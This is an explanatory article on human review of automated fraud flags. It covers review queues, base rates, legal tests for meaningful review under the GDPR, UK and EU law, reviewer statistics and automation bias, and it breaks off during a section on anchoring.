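# Human review of automated decisions: rubber-stamping, and what happens when staff are retrained for other roles

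## How an automated flag reaches a human reviewer

Human review of automated decisions means having a person check a software system's output before or after it takes effect. It is a standard part of fraud control. Banks, online shops, benefit agencies and ride-hailing companies use software to flag some payments, claims or accounts as possibly fraudulent, and an employee, called a reviewer, then confirms or rejects each flag (in banks, an alert). Organisations keep reviewers because the software makes many mistakes and, in the European Union, also because data-protection law gives people a right not to be subject to serious decisions made by software alone.

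Human review can become a rubber stamp, meaning its outcome does not depend on the evidence in the case. Reviewers can also leave the process when their employer redeploys them, which means moving them to different work, usually after retraining.

### From order to decision

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with fraud analysts at a large, unnamed online merchant. A statistical model (a random forest, which pools the results of many decision trees) gives each order a risk score between 0 and 1,000. The merchant automatically approves orders that score below 500, which are 82.1% of the total, and rejects those above 617, another 3.2%. The remaining 14.7% fall into a review band and wait for an analyst. The merchant also has rules that send some orders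 from outside the band to review. These made up 6.2% of the transactions in the researchers' data, which came from the autumn of 2019, so roughly four orders in five never reach a person.

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, writes the same arrangement in general form, with two thresholds on a score S:

- approve if S ≤ λ_L
- review if λ_L < S < λ_H
- block if S ≥ λ_H

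At the merchant, λ_L is about 500 and λ_H about 617. Changing either value changes how many cases analysts receive, so the choice depends on staffing as well as risk. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on Brazil's instant-payment system Pix, sets its alert threshold so that the alerts would fill the working time of five analysts, then staffs the queue with six. Analysts take cases in order of arrival, at a median of six minutes each, and any alert still unresolved when its window closes counts as expired. With three analysts and the same stream of alerts, there is more work than the team can handle. The six-minute median is an assumption with no public source, so the simulator illustrates how a queue works but doesn't measure a real one.

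Some flags are raised only after a payment has gone through. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) describes card-fraud systems that combine real-time screening with a slower check afterwards. Real-time screening uses simple rules and models, and lets some fraud through to avoid blocking genuine payments. The slower check uses the card's past transactions, and its alerts go to investigators, who block the card if they confirm the fraud.

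The merchant's analysts see the billing and shipping addresses, the items in the order, the apparent location of the customer's internet connection, the type of browser and device, and the history of the card or account. They can approve the order, reject it, or escalate it to a senior analyst, who does further research or contacts the customer. Escalation is much more likely to lead to the right decision, but it takes far more time. Some kinds of fraud leave little evidence on the screen. *PixSim* assumes that analysts stop 85% of the account takeovers they review, where a strange device may reveal the thief, but only 55% of the cases in which a fraudster has talked the victim into authorising the payment.

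Either kind of wrong decision can cost the merchant money. If an analyst approves a fraudulent order, the cardholder disputes the charge, and the merchant loses the goods, returns the money and pays a surcharge. Over time, a lax merchant also attracts more fraud and risks penalties from card processors. If the analyst rejects an honest order, the merchant may lose the sale and perhaps the customer. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated, partly by asking the analysts, that a missed fraud costs three times the value of the order and a wrongful rejection costs 0.8 times. The 0.8 combines a 50% chance of losing the sale with a 10% chance of losing a customer whose future business is worth three times the order (0.5 + 0.1 × 3). With these estimates, rejecting an order costs less on average than approving it once the chance of fraud exceeds about 21%.

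The truth about a case emerges late, if at all. Deng points out that outcomes arrive through investigations, disputes and chargebacks (payments that a bank takes back from the merchant), and that the decision itself affects which outcomes anyone sees. A missed fraud comes back as a dispute, but an honest order that the merchant rejected leaves no such trace unless the customer complains. The appeal, the last stage of the path, is therefore an important source of information about wrongful rejections as well as a remedy for the person affected. A shopper may appeal with a phone call or not bother, since another card or shop will do, but a person who has lost an income over a flag has much more at stake.

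### False flags and the base rate

A false positive is a flag on a legitimate case. A false negative is a fraudulent case that gets through, whether the software missed it or a reviewer cleared it. The number of each depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that are fraudulent.

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent, and its software flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones.

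| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are really fraudulent, here 900 out of 5,850, or about 15%. The other 85% of flags fall on honest people, even though the software wrongly flags only one honest claim in twenty, because there are 99 honest claims for every fraudulent one. With b for the base rate, s for the share of fraud caught and f for the share of honest cases flagged:

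precision = b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f)

Real base rates can be much lower than 1%. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, puts card fraud in 2024 at 0.033% of the value of payments and about 0.015% of their number, or about 150 frauds in a million payments. Of that million, the software from the example would catch 135 frauds and flag almost 50,000 honest payments, so only about one flag in 370 would be correct. To restore precision to 15% while still catching 90% of the fraud, it would have to flag no more than about one in 1,300 honest payments.

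About 15% of orders in the merchant's review band were fraudulent, the same share as in the worked example. That is much higher than the share among all orders, because the score has already filtered out most of the safe ones, but most of the orders an analyst reviews still come from honest customers. Other merchants seem to be in a similar position. In Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), an industry survey, merchants screened 21% of orders by hand, down from 25% in 2024, and declined 18% of those they screened. The 18% doesn't measure precision, because merchants presumably declined some honest customers and approved some fraudulent ones.

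People use "false-positive rate" to mean either the share of honest cases that are flagged or the share of flags that are false. In the worked example, the software flags 5% of honest claims, and 85% of its flags are false. Most merchants in Visa's survey put their rate of false positives on orders between 2% and 10%, but most of their flags could still be wrong.

### The positions a person can hold

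A person can enter this path at several points, which *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) divides into two kinds. Someone is constitutive of a decision, or "in the loop", if the process cannot produce it without them. Someone is corrective, or "on the loop", if the process produces a result by default and they can prevent, change or override it. The paper compares the constitutive person to a gate and the corrective one to a switch.

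Requiring a human's approval and allowing a human veto can look almost the same. On an older ten-step scale of automation that Baum and Laux discuss, the computer carries out its suggestion at level 5 if the human approves, and at level 6 unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. The two levels are one step apart on the scale, but Baum and Laux consider the difference one of kind. This is understandable, because if the human does nothing, the computer goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5.

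The merchant's analysts are a gate, because an order in the review band is held until one of them acts. If the merchant instead shipped every such order after an hour unless somebody objected, the analysts would become supervisors who can intervene, and an order that nobody had opened would still ship.

An auditor looks at decisions after they have taken effect, typically in logs or samples, and can change how the system treats future cases. Baum and Laux count a person as a supervisor if they can still step in before the output takes effect, which includes someone who checks a day's decisions in one batch before their release. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed a clear case of after-the-fact review outside fraud, in which eight university tutors each read at least five anonymised conversations a week between students and an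 AI learning assistant and gave feedback on the assistant's behaviour. In fraud work, Deng proposes that analysts check a random sample of the cases the software would otherwise handle alone. This is the only direct evidence on whether the automatic decisions are good, but it takes time from the same analysts who work through the ordinary queue. Baum and Laux also give a role to people who set limits in advance and revise them in the light of results, which at the merchant would be whoever chose the limits of 500 and 617.

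The appeal handler fits Baum and Laux's scheme less neatly. They describe after-the-fact correction as aimed at future behaviour, but a handler who reverses a suspension already in force is correcting an individual decision too late to prevent it. Perhaps the simplest reading is that an appeal starts a new decision process in which the handler is the gate. Baum and Laux allow for this reading because they always tie a role to a particular process. Similarly, the card investigator is a gate for the decision to block the card, but not for the payment that has already gone through.

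The European Union's directive on platform work includes all these positions. It covers people who find work through apps such as Uber, and member states had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account (a gate). Platforms must employ enough people with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so (supervisors). Platforms must also evaluate the effect of automated decisions on workers at least every two years (an audit). A worker who asks for a review of a decision must get a reasoned written reply within two weeks (an appeal).

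Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat these positions as roles, more than one of which may be held by the same person. For example, a radiologist who uses a diagnostic program can override its result for one patient and also report a pattern of errors to the people who maintain it. Baum and Laux are more worried about combining roles, because a person whose approval keeps the process moving is part of it and finds it harder to keep critical distance. They recommend placing an independent overseer at another level of the organisation. They also argue that requiring approval does not by itself provide oversight. Someone who must click "approve" on every case and does so without judgment is in the loop but provides no oversight, so a well-prepared supervisor with a working veto may protect people better.

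Gatekeepers, supervisors, auditors and appeal handlers all work on what the system has produced. A redeployed worker does something else, such as serving customers or handling work that never passes through the software. Training reviewers for another job therefore has no direct effect on how well flags are checked, unlike training them to check flags better. Redeployment does change the process they leave behind, but how depends on their position. If an organisation moves its gatekeepers, cases pile up until it finds other reviewers or lets the software decide alone. If it moves its supervisors, decisions continue as before, and outsiders may not notice the change.

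### Confirming and clearing without scrutiny

A reviewer who rubber-stamps a flag decides on it without examining it. The reviewer may uphold the flag, which puts innocent people at risk of a penalty, or close it as a false positive, which can let real fraud through.

A dispute between Uber and some of its drivers illustrates the danger of reviewers simply confirming a flag. Uber had deactivated the drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and they lost income. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, nobody at the company had heard their side. Uber maintained that members of a risk team in Kraków investigated each case by hand after a signal of possible fraud. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", so the decisions counted as solely automated, according to Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister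 who advised the drivers' lawyer. Uber had failed to prove that its reviewers did anything substantial, and the court could point to no case in which the team had spoken with a driver after a temporary block before deciding. The finding did not concern whether the drivers had committed fraud.

A hypothetical analyst who cleared every order in the merchant's review band without opening it would be right about 85% of the time, but would let through every fraud in the band. On the cost weights above, and if all orders were of equal value, this would cost the merchant 0.45 times the average order per case (0.15 × 3), compared with 0.68 times for rejecting every order unread (0.85 × 0.8). Clearing orders unread would therefore cost this merchant less than confirming the flags unread. The weights cover only the merchant's money, though, and when an agency stops someone's benefits on a false flag,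 the claimant bears most of the cost.

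## What separates a real review from a rubber stamp

The Amsterdam court treated Uber's deactivations as automated decisions because the company could not show that its reviewers had done anything substantive. Legislatures and regulators have also tried to define what a person must do for a review to count. Their definitions largely overlap, but they mostly cover the reviewer's position and conduct rather than whether the review catches mistakes.

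### The legal tests

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the EU's highest court reads this as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. The regulation's preamble lists monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a purpose such a law may serve. A benefit agency could therefore let software decide alone if the law authorised it, but people would keep a right to human intervention and to challenge the result.

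Article 22 prohibits only decisions that are "solely" automated, so it would be worth very little if a click from an employee were enough to escape it. European data-protection authorities addressed this in guidelines of February 2018, which Spain's regulator, the AEPD, quotes in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement", and a decision remains solely automated if someone routinely applies the software's profiles without any real influence on the result. The review must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

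The court's 2023 judgment, usually called SCHUFA, widened the rule further. SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender turned down a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but not how it had weighted her data, and argued that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation of the score, and the lender generally couldn't give one because it didn't have the information.

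The ruling concerns a credit score that one company passes to another, so it doesn't settle how to treat a bank whose own staff review its fraud alerts. But a bank that buys fraud scores from a vendor looks quite similar to OQ's lender. Under the ruling, the score's effect is relevant as well as the reviewer's conduct. A loan officer might read every file and still refuse nearly everyone with a low score, in which case the score arguably played the "determining role" that concerned the court.

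Britain has replaced its own version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose provisions on this came fully into force on 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can specify by regulation what does and doesn't count. The Act also relaxed the prohibition, so organisations may now generally let software make significant decisions about people if they inform those people, hear their representations, and let them obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

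For the intelligence services, the same Act uses a much weaker test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A rubber-stamped decision would not count as entirely automated, because the reviewer had the opportunity but didn't use it.

The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out the ordinary test in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026), draft guidance updated on 31 March. A reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, have the discretion and authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limitations, and consider the data behind the decision. The test applies to every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough, and the random checks that Deng proposes would not turn the unchecked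 decisions into human ones. The consultation closed on 29 May, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026). The law firm Edwin Coe, in its briefing *AI and recruitment*, expected a final version later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice.

The timing of human review may be a problem for banks. Under the draft guidance, a person must be involved before the organisation applies the decision, and freezing a bank account over suspected fraud is given as an example of a decision that can be significant. A bank that lets software freeze an account and has an investigator look at it the next morning would therefore seem to have made an automated decision, however careful the investigator is. This may well be lawful under the new British rules, but the customer is then entitled to the safeguards.

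Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" systems to design them so that overseers can understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

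None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, came into force days earlier and postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, reports that critics fear companies will rush risky systems to market before the deadline. But systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2030 even if nobody changes them.

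Many fraud reviewers will not come under Article 14. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to benefits, and to reduce or reclaim them, so it probably covers a benefit agency's fraud flags. But its entry on credit scoring excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so any requirement for human review of a bank's alerts would have to come from data-protection law or banking supervision.

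Officials at the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes rules for banks operating in the EU, discussed human review in May 2026 interviews reported in The Business Times' *Bank CEOs' AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*. Ruta Merkeviciute, its head of digital finance, wants people to check results at numerous points along a chain of AI processes instead of only at the end, partly because of false positives in fraud detection. Her colleague Alain Otaegui accepted a high degree of automation in fraud detection, but said that banks "need to retain at least some minimum level of human on the loop". In Baum and Laux's terms, that human is a supervisor with a veto rather than a gate. The officials' remarks are not binding, and neither of them said how much oversight the minimum is.

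The shortest test comes from American health insurance, where a software recommendation to deny a claim is much like a flag. Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025) took effect after 30 June 2026. Before an insurer denies a claim or a request for treatment as medically unnecessary, its medical director must "individually review the denial", exercise "independent medical judgment", and not "rely solely on recommendations from any other source". The enacted text never mentions AI, so it applies equally to a director who signs whatever a junior colleague suggests. An earlier House version would have banned using AI to deny such claims and made it unprofessional conduct for a clinician to deny one without reviewing it, but neither provision became law. The Act covers only denials, so an insurer may still approve claims without reviewing them.

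Utah will also require independent medical judgment from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend* (2026). A bill before Oklahoma's legislature in early 2026 would have required a qualified professional to review each determination. But the reviewer could have complied by agreeing with the AI every time, because the bill neither required independent judgment nor stopped the reviewer from relying on the AI's output (Mondaq, *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions*, 2026).

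### Authority, competence, information and time

Reviewers need the power to change the result, the knowledge to judge it, the facts of the case and enough time to consider them. The rules cover some of these conditions better than others.

| | Authority | Competence | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | Power to change the decision | Required | All the relevant data | Not mentioned |
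| AEPD | Power to alter the outcome, without pressure | Training in the subject and the system | Case data, context and the system's limits | Enough for each decision |
| ICO draft guidance | Discretion to alter the decision | Training in the system's logic and risks | Data and factors behind the decision | Before the decision takes effect, but no minimum |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Power to disregard or reverse the output | Competence and training | Understanding of the system and its output | Not mentioned |
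| Arizona | No denial without the director's review | A medical director | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Time is the condition that lawmakers most often leave out. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) lists the lack of any provision on the duration of oversight among the AI Act's weaknesses. The AEPD gives the example of a qualified and properly equipped person who must decide on 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long. That means reading about 21 pages a minute for eight hours, with no breaks or other duties. An organisation could meet every other condition and still make real review impossible by assigning too many cases.

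Reviewers may also have less authority in practice than on paper. The AEPD asks whether an organisation limits how many decisions a reviewer may dispute, whether disputing them has unpleasant consequences, and whether heavy investment in the system discourages people from questioning it. A reviewer who can reverse a flag with one click, but has to explain each reversal to a manager and never has to explain a confirmation, has rather weak authority. The platform-work directive addresses this problem by protecting reviewers who override the system.

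Even when all four conditions seem to be met, the review may not take place. *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on recruitment software by the regulator ICO, describes a manager who receives each job candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. The manager is trained to review everyone but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red candidates' rejections solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. Most employers it dealt with believed that their software only supported decisions, but they could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications.

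In this case, the same manager, with the same powers and the same screen, gives some candidates a real review and rubber-stamps others. Fraud teams could easily do the same by studying the alerts that look interesting and closing the rest. The conditions therefore make a real review possible, but finding out whether one has happened requires looking at the decisions themselves.

### A statistical test

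If a reviewer is using the evidence, false flags should be overturned more often than true ones. A simple measure of this is the difference between two chances:

discrimination = chance of overturning a false flag − chance of overturning a true flag

"Discrimination" here is the statistical term for telling two things apart, in this case false flags and true ones. Medical statisticians call the same measure Youden's index and use it to judge diagnostic tests. A reviewer who overturns every false flag and no true ones scores 100 percentage points, and a reviewer whose decisions are unrelated to whether the flags are true scores zero.

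Suppose software raises 1,000 flags, of which 300 are true and 700 are false, so precision is 30%. Reviewer A overturns 100 flags at random. On average, these include 70 false flags and 30 true ones, or 10% of each kind, so A's discrimination is zero. Of the 900 flags that remain, 270 are true, so precision is still 30%. Reviewer B also overturns 100 flags, all of them false. That is 14.3% of the false flags and none of the true ones, and precision rises to 300 out of 900, or 33.3%.

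| | False flags overturned (of 700) | True flags overturned (of 300) | Override rate | Discrimination | Precision afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A (random) | 70 | 30 | 10% | 0 points | 30% |
| Reviewer B (only false flags) | 100 | 0 | 10% | 14.3 points | 33.3% |
| Reviewer who overturns only true flags | 0 | 100 | 10% | −33.3 points | 22.2% |
| Reviewer who upholds everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 points | 30% |
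| Perfect reviewer | 700 | 0 | 70% | 100 points | 100% |

The first three reviewers have the same override rate, though one does nothing useful, one helps and one does harm. The reason is clear from the algebra. Write p for the share of flags that are true, f for the chance of overturning a false flag and t for the chance of overturning a true one:

override rate = (1 − p)·f + p·t

precision after review = p·(1 − t) / (p·(1 − t) + (1 − p)·(1 − f))

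Many different pairs of f and t give the same override rate, but precision improves only if f is larger than t, meaning that discrimination is positive. Positive discrimination means the review does some good, but the size of the figure matters as much as its sign. In the table, Reviewer B never overturns a correct flag but still upholds 600 false ones.

The same measure identifies a reviewer who clears alerts without scrutiny. Suppose a bank's software raises 1,000 alerts, of which 20 are real. A reviewer who closes them all unread is right 98% of the time but catches no fraud. This reviewer overturns every alert, true or false, so discrimination is zero. Now suppose a colleague examines the alerts, catches 15 of the 20 frauds and wrongly upholds 50 of the 980 false alerts. The colleague is right only 94.5% of the time, so a manager who ranked the two by accuracy would reward the wrong one.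 But the colleague overturns 94.9% of the false alerts and 25% of the true ones, a discrimination of about 70 points.

A discrimination figure of zero doesn't prove that the reviewer was careless. If a deceived victim authorised the payment, for example, even an attentive analyst may do no better than chance. The review still adds nothing in that case, and training or discipline won't fix it, but a phone call to the customer might.

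A positive figure can also overstate the reviewer's contribution. If Reviewer B had found the 100 false flags simply by overturning the flags with the lowest risk scores, the organisation could have got the same result without B by raising the score at which the software flags a case. A better test is to compare flags with roughly the same score. A reviewer who overturns false flags more often than true ones within such a group is using information that the score doesn't reflect.

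The biggest difficulty is knowing which flags were true, because disputes and appeals reveal only some of the mistakes. An organisation can get a fairer estimate by thoroughly investigating a random sample a second time, or by seeding cases whose answers it already knows. Even then, estimates are rough when fraud is rare. In the bank example, the colleague missed 5 of 20 real alerts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 49% for the underlying miss rate.

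### What override rates and review times can show

Organisations can usually calculate the override rate, the share of automated decisions that reviewers change, because they don't need to know which decisions were correct. Poland's scheme for profiling unemployed people is a well-known example of a very low rate. From 2014, job centres used a computerised interview to sort people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks could change the profile but did so in only about 0.6% of cases, according to figures publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. The foundation suggested that clerks lacked time, feared trouble with their superiors or believed the computer was objective. The government ended the scheme in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of its legal basis.

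It is tempting to conclude that the clerks were rubber-stamping, and they may well have been. The override rate alone can't establish this, since clerks would also rarely intervene if the profiles were nearly always right. What it does provide is an upper limit on how many errors they corrected:

share of errors corrected ≤ override rate / share of outputs that are wrong

If 10% of the profiles were wrong, the Polish clerks corrected at most 6% of the mistakes, even if every change they made was an improvement. If only 1% were wrong, they could have corrected as many as 60%. This upper limit depends on the error rate, which nobody can infer from the clerks' behaviour.

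Fraud flags are different because so many of them are known to be false. If only 15% of flags are correct, as at the merchant in the previous section, an override rate of 0.6% means that reviewers cleared at most 0.7% of the honest people the software flagged. A very low override rate is then strong evidence that the review is failing. A high rate is harder to interpret. If 98% of alerts are false, careful investigators would override 98% of them, but someone who closed nearly every alert unread would have roughly the same rate. But if the override rate is higher than the share of flags that are false, reviewers must have overturned some true flags.

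Regulators seem to understand that frequent agreement with a system doesn't by itself prove rubber-stamping. In early advice, summarised in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO said organisations should look for reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. A minimum override rate would be a poor remedy, because a reviewer could meet a 10% target by overturning every tenth flag without assessing any of them.

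A very short review time can rule out a real review, but a long one can't confirm it. The best-known figure comes from the American insurer Cigna. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software first checked whether the treatment matched the diagnosis, and doctors then signed off on denying the mismatches in batches. Cigna disputed the report's portrayal and said that the process took place after treatment, so it didn't deny anyone care.

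Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. But the average doesn't show how many denials were wrong or how long a doctor spent on any one claim, since a doctor who approves a batch with one click may spend no time on most of it. If the software had matched every code correctly, reading the files might have changed few of the results. That would be no defence under a rule like Arizona's, which requires the medical director to review each denial individually, however accurate the software is. Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California, and in March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. A ruling at that stage decides whether the claims are legally plausible, not whether the allegations are true.

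Longer review times don't necessarily mean more careful review, because six minutes on an alert may be spent examining the customer's history or copying the software's findings into a form. Experienced reviewers may also be both faster and better. Perhaps the most useful measure is the full distribution of times, compared with the minimum time needed to open and read the relevant documents. If reviews average four minutes but a third take less than ten seconds, nobody read the cases in that third, and the average alone would not show it. Comparing the times for confirmed and cleared flags would also show which decision reviewers find easier to make without looking at the case.

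### False assurance and misplaced blame

Some scholars doubt that better definitions will help. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. They follow bad advice, reject good advice and often can't tell the two apart. Green also argued that if oversight doesn't work but everyone believes it does, the requirement makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. Officials and vendors can answer criticism by saying that a human makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, attention falls on that human instead of on the people who bought or built the system.

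Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) names this shifting of blame after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a failure over which they had little control. Unlike a car's crumple zone, this arrangement protects the technological system and leaves the operator to take the blame.

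In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for the operator to become complacent, and it alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision. Prosecutors charged the operator and not the company. There was some basis for blaming her, since she was supposed to be watching the road, but Uber had given her a job that people do badly. Fraud reviewers could end up in a similar position. Someone who must clear hundreds of alerts a day will eventually sign off a bad one, and the file will show that person's name.

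Accountability is one of the usual reasons for requiring human oversight. Corrêa and colleagues argue that oversight makes it easier to assign liability to particular overseers, whereas an AI system can't be liable for anything. That is true, but it is also how a moral crumple zone comes about. Whether it is fair to assign liability to a reviewer depends on the four conditions. It seems reasonable to hold reviewers responsible if they had the authority, knowledge, information and time to catch a mistake and ignored it. If the employer withheld any of these, responsibility should lie mainly with the employer.

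The law can encourage nominal review. In Britain, the rights to information, human intervention and challenge under the new provisions apply only to solely automated decisions, so an organisation that claims meaningful human involvement avoids these safeguards. If the claim is false, the organisation may give the person affected neither a real review nor the protections it owes them. The employers in the ICO's recruitment study were in this position, whether or not they realised it. The ICO told them to either give every candidate a real review or apply the safeguards.

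Human review can work, despite the failures Green documents. In *Human Oversight Done Right* (2023), the economist Johannes Walter accepts much of the criticism but cites a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which decision-makers in a real workplace overruled many erroneous recommendations. Success depends on the task, the system, the information and the reviewer's expertise, and Walter concludes that lawmakers should require evidence that oversight works for each high-risk use. The simplest test would compare outcomes under human oversight with those that would have occurred if nobody had intervened. For fraud flags, the software's record already shows what would have happened without the reviewer, but establishing which flags were correct is expensive.

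Walter went further in The Parliament Magazine and proposed requiring randomised trials before high-risk systems are approved. Such a trial might send only some cases to a reviewer and compare the errors in the two groups. This would be difficult with live accusations of fraud, since it would deliberately leave some people without a review. Using past cases with known outcomes would avoid that problem, but reviewers may behave differently when they know nobody's benefits are at stake. The EU did not include such a requirement in the AI Act.

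Green's position is closer to Walter's than Walter suggests in describing Green as someone who would abandon human oversight. Green wants a government agency to justify using the algorithm at all, to show empirical evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and to obtain public approval before it adopts the system. Both would put the burden of proof on the organisation. They differ more over what should happen when oversight doesn't work. In the policy brief, Walter says that nobody should rely on oversight that tests show doesn't prevent harm, and suggests that the law might limit or prohibit it. In the magazine, Walter says that a system whose biases oversight cannot prevent should not be implemented in its current form. The second remedy is much better for someone facing a false accusation of fraud, because dismissing an ineffective reviewer saves money and ends the pretence of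 oversight but leaves every false flag in place.

The GDPR's accountability principle already requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies with data-protection rules, and Uber lost its argument in Amsterdam because it lacked such evidence. This evidence usually concerns procedure: who looked at the case, what they could see and whether they had the power to change the decision. Green's and Walter's proposals would also require evidence of results. For instance, a benefit agency would have to show that its reviewers overturn false flags substantially more often than true ones before citing their involvement as a protection for claimants.

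## Why reviewers come to agree with the system

A reviewer with enough authority, knowledge, information and time to overturn a wrong flag may still confirm it. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence or to miss a problem because the system didn't raise it. Researchers have proposed several causes. In fraud work, some of these would lead reviewers to confirm wrong flags, and others would lead them to clear correct ones.

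### Less checking when the system is usually right

Much of the early research on automation bias concerned aircraft cockpits. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

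Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct information was on the same screen. Almost a quarter of them obeyed all six, and only one obeyed none. In fraud work, missing an unannounced event is like missing a fraud that the software didn't flag, and obeying a wrong instruction is like confirming a false flag.

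The aid still improved the students' overall results, from 83.68 correct responses out of 100 to 88.67. But a student who followed every instruction from the aid and never looked at the gauges would have scored 88. The aided students caught some of the aid's errors but lost nearly as many points through mistakes when the aid was right, so their supervision added less than one point.

One explanation is that checking a reliable system rarely turns anything up. A check is worth making only if

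chance of an error × chance that the check reveals it × cost of the error > cost of the check

If the system's error rate falls from one case in two to one in twenty, each check is a tenth as likely to find an error, so we would expect people to scrutinise more accurate software less. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that supports this, reporting that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

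The students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, and they still followed its wrong instructions, so this calculation doesn't fully explain their behavior. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that virtually all the professional pilots in a simulator study shut down an engine after a false fire warning, even though the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire. Afterwards the pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Skitka suggested that people also make less effort when they share a task, even with a computer, and that they may treat the computer as an authority.

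How this applies to fraud review depends on what reviewers learn from experience. With any feedback, an analyst at the merchant will learn that most flags are false and may be tempted to clear them unread. A benefits caseworker who rarely hears what became of a confirmed flag may assume the software is usually right. Neither prediction comes from an experiment with fraud flags.

### Anchoring on a score

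Anchoring is the tendency of a number seen early to pull later judgments towards it. It can affect even a reviewer who reads the whole file. Ambiguous evidence would look worse after a high risk score and better after a low one, so the reviewer's errors should lean towards the score in either case.

Researchers measure the pull as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)

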